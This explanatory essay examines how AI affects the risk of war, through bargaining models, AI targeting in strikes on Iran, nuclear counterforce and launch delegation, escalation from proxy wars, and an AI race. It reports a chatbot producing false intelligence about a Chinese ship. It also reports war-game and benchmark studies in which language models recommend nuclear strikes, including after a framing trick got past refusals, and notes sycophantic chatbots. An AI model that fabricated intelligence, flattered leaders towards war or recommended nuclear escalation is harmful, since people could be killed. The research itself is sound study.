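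In Fearon's bargaining model, reducing one side's losses from war leaves less room for a settlement only if the two sides' combined losses fall. In the earlier example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 100, and each side expects losses of 10 from fighting. Suppose AI cuts A's losses to 4 but makes its strikes so accurate that B's losses rise to 16. A now demands at least 56 and B will concede up to 76, so the range is still 20 points wide but has moved in A's favour. War could still break out if B doesn't believe A's weapons are that accurate. If B still expects losses of 10, it will refuse to concede more than 70, while A may hold out for 75.

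Rich countries could fight with few losses long before modern AI. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat. Using machines can also make an incident less likely to escalate. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because, he said, killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died.

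Many people have died in the war in Ukraine despite the use of drones, which have made it extremely dangerous to cross open ground. That danger mostly hurts the attacker. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon guesses that more advanced AI would also favour defence, because better surveillance and aim help most against troops who have to expose themselves. He accepts that a side that adopts the technology early can still gain ground, as Azerbaijan did when drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

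If Fearon is right, AI should discourage governments from starting wars of conquest. But it could also make wars harder to stop. When neither army can advance and both can replace their drones cheaply, neither side faces the defeat or exhaustion that usually forces a settlement.

### Less time to decide

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, though nobody had to judge each target that fast, because many officers can work at once and planners had presumably prepared some of the strikes beforehand. Still, Maven cuts planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Nilza Amaral, a Chatham House researcher whom Klare quotes, fears that human approval could become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends without checking it.

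On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and most of the dead were children. The school had once been part of a military base, and American intelligence records still listed it as one. An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier. Investigators found that others had missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not share information, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

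It is still unclear how much AI was to blame for the strike, and as of late October the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. In March, American officials attributed the strike to human error rather than new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Both accounts could be true, because software that relies on old records will recommend targets that are out of date. A human check would not necessarily have helped, because, as Semafor explains, reviewers who had the same outdated information had little reason to doubt it.

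The usual reply is that AI gives commanders better information, which should prevent mistakes of this kind. It plausibly could have prevented the one in Minab, since satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The retired officer who founded Project Maven said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. AI could make strikes more careful if commanders use the time they save for checking, but in Iran they seem to have used much of it to strike more targets.

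Choosing targets quickly is different from going to war quickly. The United States chose when to open its campaign against Iran. The argument about time is strongest for the side under attack, which has less choice. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how the leaders of a nuclear power might fear losing a fast conventional war before they could make a reasoned decision about their nuclear weapons. They might then plan to launch on the first warning of an attack, or authorise commanders in advance to launch on their own. Leaders in a hurry also tend to rely on snap judgements.

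Horowitz replies that nuclear powers already have plans for losing a conventional war quickly, so the situation would not be entirely new to them. Horowitz also argues that AI might detect a missile launch sooner and give leaders a few more minutes to think. Those minutes could be valuable, because a missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents. But a faster warning can still be false, and leaders gain time only if they don't act earlier in response.

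Speed also gives armies a reason to remove people from decisions altogether. A drone that has to wait for permission may lose to one that doesn't, and a drone whose communications are jammed can't receive permission at all. The Pentagon seems to want this option. In 2026 it pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and labelled the company a "Supply Chain Risk" when it refused. But armed forces also have a strong reason for caution, since they want to control their own weapons and have little use for unreliable ones.

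### Doubt about who is stronger

A government can use satellites to count a rival's tanks, but not to judge the quality of the software in them. This makes it harder for the two sides to agree on who would win, and therefore on the terms of a settlement. Horowitz adds that people tend to overrate a new technology at first and then underrate it after it disappoints. A government may start a war it can't win because it overrates its own AI, or refuse terms it should accept because it underrates its rival's.

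Better intelligence could reduce these errors. AI can help a government estimate how many weapons a rival has, where they are and how well its army performs in exercises. Militaries also learn which systems work by watching other countries' wars, and those around the world have studied Ukraine closely. This argument is fairly convincing for drones and missiles, which leave visible traces. It is weaker for cyber weapons, because a government that reveals how it would break into a rival's systems gives the rival a chance to shut it out. Japan likewise could not have revealed its plan of attack in 1904 without giving Russia a chance to prepare.

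Fearon also argues, more surprisingly, that cyber weapons might help keep the peace by making everyone less confident. A general who suspects that an enemy has hacked the army's communications will hesitate to begin a complicated operation. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.5, with the same prize and costs of 10 each. A demands at least 65 and B will concede at most 60, so they can't agree. If fear of hacking makes each side lower its estimate of its own chances by 0.1, A will accept 55 and B will concede up to 70, so a settlement becomes possible.

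The effect depends on both sides having doubts. If A has secretly broken into B's systems and thinks it has a 0.85 chance of winning, it will demand at least 75, while an unsuspecting B will offer no more than 60. Fearon says shared doubt favors peace only mildly, and he accepts that a large, one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help an attacker, at least for a while.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

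Nuclear powers hide some of their weapons, usually in submarines and on trucks that carry missile launchers, to protect their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as second-strike capability. AI could combine drone and satellite images quickly enough to follow the trucks. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines, and software could work out where to search next.

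According to pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, so a surprise attack could destroy them there with little searching. A government that fears such an attack may put its forces on hair-trigger alert and treat ambiguous signals as the start of a war. *Against racing to AGI* describes this as an important way AI could undermine deterrence, even if nobody attempts a first strike.

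Fearon replies that a disarming first strike would remain far too risky. The attacker has to find and destroy every submarine, truck, bomber and buried warhead at nearly the same time, and it can never rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy. Suppose a country has 100 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each weapon, the overall chance would be about 90 per cent, but the attacker would have no good way of knowing whether the true figure was 99.9 or 99.

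The defender can also make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, moving weapons at random, disconnecting command systems from outside networks, or even putting submarines in a large lake where enemy submarine hunters can't follow. Horowitz also says that a truck may have moved by the time a missile arrives, and that small underwater drones have limited power and can't easily send messages through water. Fearon thinks better missile defence would not solve the attacker's problem either, because nuclear weapons can arrive by other routes. Smugglers could bring in a small device, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in June 2025 and hit airfields that housed nuclear-capable bombers.

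Fearon's argument is weakest on timing. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that American shipbuilders began the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up science, a rival's ability to find nuclear weapons might improve much faster than a country can update its arsenal. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* goes further and argues that existing deterrents will eventually stop protecting a nuclear power that lacks comparable AI.

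Fearon accepts that the speed of countermeasures depends on politics and organisation. Some are quick, such as sending more submarines to sea or moving launcher trucks out of their garrisons, but these can be dangerous because a state that disperses its launchers in a crisis may seem to be preparing an attack. Fearon also mentions hiding nuclear devices abroad in advance, which would risk accident, theft and discovery.

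Fearon is probably right that a sane leader would not launch a planned first strike, at least against a country with varied and well-hidden forces. This is less reassuring in a crisis, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike. Leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so even a false belief that a rival can find their submarines could lead them to attack first. Smaller nuclear powers with few hidden weapons have the most reason to worry.

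### Delegating the launch

A country that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might arrange for retaliation without them. The Soviet Union built such a system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and could not get a response from the general staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to broadcast the order. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. In 2019 two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI.

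A reasonable argument for such systems is that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait to see whether a warning is real instead of launching at the first sign of an attack. The main argument against them is that warnings are often false. Kempkey and colleagues report that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week.

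In 1983 a Soviet system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it had malfunctioned. Later that year, Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) connects the Able Archer scare with VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike.

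AI might recognise missile launches more accurately than the systems of the 1980s. However, engineers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks, because there have been almost no real ones, and an enemy might try to fool it. Automation bias could also make an officer in Stanislav Petrov's position more willing to accept a false alarm.

The United States said in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. These statements probably reflect what their armed forces want anyway, because leaders dislike giving up control of such weapons. Russia is a partial exception. It has announced Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy's coast for years.

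Horowitz's explanation for when states will take such risks seems sound. The more confident a government is that it could retaliate, the less it needs dangerous automation. On this view, Fearon's countermeasures would both protect submarines and make governments less tempted to delegate the launch to machines. Horowitz admits that there is no empirical evidence yet, because nuclear powers have only just begun to adopt modern AI.

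### How small wars could draw in great powers

Most research on AI and war is about the great powers, but most wars involve weaker states and armed groups. Kempkey and colleagues examined what they call non-great-power conflict, which includes civil wars, proxy wars and wars between a great power and a weaker state. To test the common assumption that such wars pose far less catastrophic risk than great-power war, they drew up causal models of how these wars might lead to war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism or loss of control over AI. For the first two models, they used published research and historical cases to judge whether AI would raise or lower each factor.

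Their first model follows a single war step by step. A small war breaks out, great powers join on opposing sides, their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and they either defuse it or fight each other. The formula is:

Risk of great-power war = rate of small wars × rate of great-power involvement × rate of escalation × (1 − rate of de-escalation)

Kempkey and colleagues don't give numbers for this calculation, so the following figures are invented. Suppose there are 60 small wars a year, great powers back opposing sides in 10 per cent of them, 2 per cent of those produce serious pressure to escalate, and leaders defuse 95 per cent of these cases. The result is 60 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.006 great-power wars a year, or about one every 170 years. If AI raises the 2 per cent to 3 and lowers the 95 per cent to 90, the result is 60 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.018, or about one every 56 years.

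The risk triples, mostly because de-escalation fails more often. When its success rate falls from 95 to 90 per cent, the share of dangerous cases that leaders fail to defuse doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. If the formula is roughly right, anything that damages communication in a crisis could matter more than a few extra small wars.

The strongest evidence against the model is that none of the Cold War's dozens of proxy wars led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues answer that the danger was high but leaders managed it, sometimes barely. In 1973, for example, a war between Israel and its neighbours led the United States to raise its military alert level to DEFCON 3. The lack of a direct war settles little. Under the invented figures, the chance of no great-power war over 45 years would be 76 per cent at a risk of 0.006 a year, and still 44 per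 cent at 0.018. The evidence against the model is also weaker if China counts as a great power, because Chinese and American soldiers fought each other in Korea.

Cold War leaders were helped in managing crises by having channels for talking to each other, usually having hours to decide, and understanding each other's nuclear red lines. The great powers' ties to the forces they backed were also loose enough that they didn't have to answer for everything those forces did. AI could weaken some of these protections. An autonomous weapon in a proxy war might attack a great power's ship or aircraft by mistake, and fake videos could make it harder to establish what happened. Sharing intelligence and targets more closely with the forces it backs could also make it harder for a great power to deny involvement.

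Some current disputes look especially vulnerable to escalation. A clash between Chinese and Philippine ships near Second Thomas Shoal, in the South China Sea, could trigger America's defence treaty with the Philippines. At least six outside states support one side or the other in Sudan's civil war. India and Pakistan now have rival great-power backers.

But proxies can also keep great powers apart. Russia fought through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014 without a direct clash with NATO, and the danger of one rose sharply when it sent in its own army in 2022. Cheap AI weapons could make it easier for great powers both to join a war secretly and to stay out of direct combat. One rate in the formula may therefore rise as another falls, and multiplying them as if they were independent could give a misleading answer.

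A second model covers small wars that don't escalate but can make great-power war more likely. It multiplies the usual rate of great-power crises by the share that become wars, then by an "instability effect", which is 1 if small wars make no difference and more than 1 if they raise the risk. Small wars could increase the instability effect by pushing weaker states to change protectors, as several Sahel countries did when they expelled French forces and turned to Russia. They also let armies test AI weapons and share what they learn. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange drone parts, designs and battlefield lessons from Ukraine.

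Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that small wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, but much less sure that this makes great-power war more likely. If AI favours defence, as the war in Ukraine may indicate, its spread could discourage attacks. Overall, they conclude that more small wars would probably raise the risk of great-power war as AI advances, and that the assumption of a large gap between small wars and great-power war is poorly supported.

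They warn that their ratings give the direction of each change, not its size. A "likely" increase means that the risk will probably go up, but the increase could be tiny. Their conclusions also depend on weaker states and armed groups getting capable AI, and they don't predict when that will happen. Their work is a good reason to study small wars more closely, but it can't show how much of the total danger comes from small wars, because they never estimate the risk of great-power war by other routes.

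## Do AI advisers push leaders towards war?

Leaders mostly act on what analysts and advisers tell them, and those people increasingly use chatbots. A chatbot could make war more likely by getting a fact wrong or recommending force, but only if someone with authority trusts its answer. In 2026, American troops prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

### The Chinese ship

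*AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China* (Menon, 2026) describes an intelligence error made with a chatbot in the spring, during the war with Iran. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used the chatbot to examine intelligence about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report.

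The report circulated across the military, armed troops prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called off the boarding.

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident on CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four unnamed sources told them about the plan to intercept the ship. In the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), only two sources described the preparations to board, and only two said that aircraft were in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

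The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not comment, according to Brittiney V's newsletter post *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026). Three senior Democratic senators then asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate this incident and the strike on the school in Minab (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Their letter relied on press reports, so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's account.

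One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", which may be too strong. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found nothing. China was furious, but the two countries came nowhere near war. Intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI. But an armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than an inspection in port, because the crew might have resisted and somebody might have died.

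The technical failure was the chatbot's answer, which the analyst then trusted enough to circulate. The second use of AI probably made things worse, because a guess formatted as a finished report looks as if several people have checked it. Commanders were also fighting a country whose nuclear programme they feared, so they had reason to believe the report and to act before the ship sailed away.

Rivalry with China had also encouraged the military to adopt AI quickly. Officials told CNN that the United States could not risk falling behind in case it had to fight China. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had promised to put leading AI models on every military network, classified or not, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*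 adds that different parts of the government were using different tools under different safety standards. Nobody has shown that the policy of rapid adoption led the analyst to use the chatbot, but it made such mistakes more likely.

Nobody asked the chatbot whether to board the ship. Most experiments have tested the other danger, that models will recommend or choose force when asked what to do.

### War games between models

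In the best-known early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues' *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), language models that are now several generations old ran invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some got into arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a much more detailed game with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each played the leader of one of two nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

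On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time. Their 30 options ranged from eight kinds of concession, including complete surrender, to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Once a side made a nuclear move, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with a more extreme one, to represent an accident.

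Payne reports tactical nuclear strikes, meaning those short of an all-out attack, in 95 per cent of the games, and threats against the enemy's cities or other strategic targets in 76 per cent. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest move any model made was to return all forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of moves. Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and strikes.

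All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which it had been told that its opponent was about to strike first. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war.

The 95 per cent figure probably overstates how often the models used nuclear weapons. It seems to count every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on the list of options, and two of those options are only threats to attack cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

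The models also differed a great deal. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time in games with no deadline, and it lost every one of those games against another model. When there was a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won three-quarters of its games. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in slow crises would have badly misjudged how it would behave in a fast one.

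### What the game rewarded

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that used more force on a turn gained territory, and a big enough lead in territory won the game. Nuclear weapons wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count dead civilians. The models could not see the numbers behind the options, but they could see who was gaining ground. A model trying to win had little reason to make a concession, because conceding would only lose it more territory.

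The instructions pushed the same way. In one scenario, leaders read that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction". In another, they would lose their allies if they backed down. One of the two leaders also had a personality that Payne described as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. That is a good answer to the worry about personality, but not to the worry about the rules, which were the same for every model.

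The effect of deadlines is uncertain for a similar reason. The scenarios with deadlines were also the ones that threatened a country's survival or promised the winner everything, so GPT-5.2 may have been responding to the stakes rather than the time limit. Payne accepts that the design can't fully separate the two.

Small changes in wording can affect what models choose even in very simple games. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Describing the same choices in moral language made the models cooperate more.

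No lives were at stake, and the models may well have treated the crisis as fiction. People also choose more aggressively in hypothetical cases. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60 per cent of Americans surveyed would approve of a nuclear strike that killed two million Iranian civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. Presumably few of them would find it as easy to order a real strike.

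### Advising instead of leading

Few people propose letting a language model run a country, so the advice models give to people matters more. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend an action in each of 151 situations written by experts in international relations. In 76 of these, the options for a nuclear-armed state in a crisis were to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. They put each question to each model five times, with the options in random order.

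Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers about crises. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. The models had no score to win and faced no opponent taking territory, which probably explains much of the difference from Payne's results.

The two results are also closer than they look, because Payne counted whole games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made around 31 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one strike in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. A model that almost never recommends a nuclear strike could still be dangerous if it advised both sides through a long crisis and they always followed its advice.

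Advice also varied from one attempt to the next. A model gave the same answer in all five attempts on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent). Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since some states do rely on early nuclear threats. But an analyst who used such answers to predict what North Korea would do could get an alarming picture that came mostly from the model.

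However, casting a model as an adviser doesn't make it cautious. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a contest, where a nuclear strike always won and the opponent could not retaliate. Some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so Touchent called the contest an academic game and told the models that their leaders expected to win. Five of the nine recommended a strike in most runs under every condition, including when their side was certain to win without one.

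GPT-5.2 took part in all three experiments, so its behaviour can be compared across them. As an adviser in Touchent's experiment, it launched in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. As an adviser in Jensen and colleagues' experiment, it recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time. As a leader in Payne's experiment, it was restrained or ruthless depending on the scenario. The rules and wording of the experiments therefore seem to matter more than whether the model leads or advises. War games can show that a model is capable of recommending a nuclear strike, but not how often it would do so in a real crisis.

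Touchent also found that some models gave different advice in different languages. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up experiment that kept the question in English, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests this may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, which is plausible but unproven. Most of the models that nearly always launched in English also did so in Japanese, but two governments using different languages could still receive quite different advice from the same model about the same crisis.

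### Are models more aggressive than people?

Neither Payne's study nor the one by Jensen and colleagues can show that models are more warlike than human leaders, because neither tested people. The closest comparison is *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which 214 national security experts and several language models played the same wargame about an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Telling a model that the players it represented were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. The game had no nuclear options, and the models are now old.

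For *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied the records of war games that the American government ran during the Cold War. He found that the officials and experts who played were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's models were much more willing to use them. But the Cold War games had very different rules from Payne's, and the players may have held back because colleagues were watching.

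### Over-reliance on machine advice

Bad advice does little harm if officials ignore it, but automation bias may lead them to accept it. Misplaced trust in a machine has already killed three airmen. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado, which the system had mistaken for an enemy missile, and an American F/A-18. A Pentagon review found that the Patriot system was largely automatic and that its operators had been trained to trust its software. The hurried checks that some Israeli officers described in Gaza also suggest misplaced trust in machines.

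Experiments show how strong this trust can be. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people brief images of enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission. Participants decided which were enemies, heard a robot's opinion and could then change their minds. The robot disagreed at random, yet people reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with and became much less accurate. The participants were students and online volunteers, so trained soldiers might have done better.

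The best evidence about officials is more reassuring. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants did not show this pattern, possibly because a recent scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, had made them more careful.

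If the pattern with stereotypes holds elsewhere, an official who already believes that a rival people is treacherous would accept a false report that they had attacked and question a true report that they had shown restraint. The same AI adviser could then strengthen opposite prejudices in two rival governments, even if it were not biased itself.

Experience with AI probably helps people judge when to trust it, but a little experience may not be enough. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with help from an algorithm or a human analyst. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust it, and people with a little experience relied on it too much. Those who knew more were better at judging when to trust it. A military that rushes to give chatbots to millions of people will have many users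 with only a little experience.

None of these studies used a modern chatbot that can argue for its recommendation, and none tested ministers or generals. Chatbots can change the minds of ordinary people, but a minister usually has human advisers who will argue back. Nobody has measured how often a model's advice changes what a government does.

### Could AI advice be calmer?

Human judgement under pressure is a low standard for AI advisers to meet. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but the frightened crew misread the data and believed that a warplane was diving at them. During the Cuban missile crisis, America's military chiefs urged President Kennedy to bomb Cuba, which held more Soviet nuclear weapons than they knew.

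Unlike a human adviser, a model doesn't get tired or have a career to protect. It can also describe how a crisis looks from the other side, which angry people find hard to do. In one of Payne's games, Claude noted that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In Touchent's English tests, Claude Opus 4.6 never recommended an unnecessary nuclear strike, even though it was instructed to win. Most models in the study by Jensen and colleagues seldom recommended nuclear use, so a leader close to ordering a strike would most likely get advice against it from a model.

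The main reason for doubt comes from Payne, who argues that fear helped to restrain Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1962, and that a model discussing nuclear war as a problem in strategy may lack whatever made them stop. Understanding a security dilemma also does not ensure that a model will avoid one. In another game, Claude identified a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway, on the grounds that backing down would invite challenges elsewhere.

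Chatbots also tend to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered and agreed with users too readily. A leader who wants a war could describe the crisis in a way that invites a hawkish answer, or keep asking until the model gives one. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, a leader who asks it five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could then show the cabinet only that answer.

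## Could the race to build advanced AI start a war?

A government that expects a rival's AI to leave it defenceless has a reason to attack while it still has a chance of winning. This would be a preventive war, fought to stop a future shift in power. A state starts a pre-emptive war because it believes an attack is only hours or days away, though writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. Nobody has yet gone to war to stop a rival's AI programme. Whether anyone would do so depends mainly on how fast leaders think AI could change the balance of power.

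### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

In Fearon's model, two sides can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, but each has to trust the other to keep it. Trust is hardest when one side is about to become much stronger.

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100 today and another 300 in the future. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. One state has a 0.5 chance of winning now, but its rival is building AI that will cut that chance to 0.1. For the declining state, war now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190.

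If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the full 100 today. In the future it could expect only 0.1 × 300 − 10 = 20 from fighting, so its rival would not need to give it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to the declining state, and it attacks. Both states would do better if the rival could promise a larger share of the future, but the rival could break that promise as soon as it had the AI.

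If the chance of winning falls only to 0.4, fighting later would be worth 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110, so peace can be worth as much as 210. A settlement is then possible if the rival gives up at least 80 of today's 100. With these numbers, the declining state attacks if it expects its future chance of winning to be below one in three.

The ceiling of 120 assumes that the rival will later concede only what it must. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) works out the most that a rising state could credibly promise. In this example, the rival could get 0.9 × 300 − 10 = 260 by fighting later, so it might give up as much as 40 to avoid a war. That raises the value of peace to 140, still far below 190.

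Powell shows that, in general, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what is left after each side takes what it could secure by fighting. Here the surplus is 400 − 190 − 190 = 20, while waiting raises what the rival could secure by 70, from 190 to 260.

A slower decline gives a different result, even if the state ends up just as weak. Suppose the future 300 arrives in three equal parts, and its chance of winning falls to 0.4, then 0.25, then 0.1. The last column below assumes the rival gives up everything in the current period and only what it must afterwards.

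| Period | Chance of winning | Value of fighting | Most that peace can offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 | 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 190 | 100 + 110 = 210 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 × 300 − 10 = 110 | 100 + 40 = 140 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.25 × 200 − 10 = 40 | 100 + 0 = 100 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 | 100 |

If a state declines slowly, peace can remain better than war for both sides, because the declining state always keeps enough strength to get a decent deal in the next period. A rising power can buy off a rival like this, but probably not one that expects to become helpless next year. The speed of a shift in power therefore matters at least as much as its size.

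Better intelligence about a rival would not always prevent war. Powell points out that Britain learned more about Hitler's aims during the 1930s and became more willing to fight, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Likewise, a state whose spies found proof that a rival was about to pull far ahead in AI could start a war that it would otherwise have avoided.

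### Could AI change the balance that fast?

People who expect a sudden shift usually expect it to come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up the development of the next. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes this view as part of the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect the leader's advantage to keep growing once AI does the research, so that even a small lead becomes impossible to close. They expect the leader to then use its AI to invent weapons and gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could disarm everyone else with little loss to itself.

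Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is the best-known supporter of this view. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) compares the effect to the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at most mental work) could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

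Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, writes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* that the United States and the Soviet Union had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction and to set up talks between their armed forces. With AI, he writes, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months, and a government might believe it had very little time left to act.

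Fearon and other sceptics argue that the shift would be slower, because even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before an army can use them. If they are right, AI would produce the gradual decline shown in the table, and a declining state would have less reason to attack. Aschenbrenner accepts that there are "many frictions" but replies that some weapons need little manufacturing. Superhuman hacking, for example, might shut down a rival's armed forces without any new factories.

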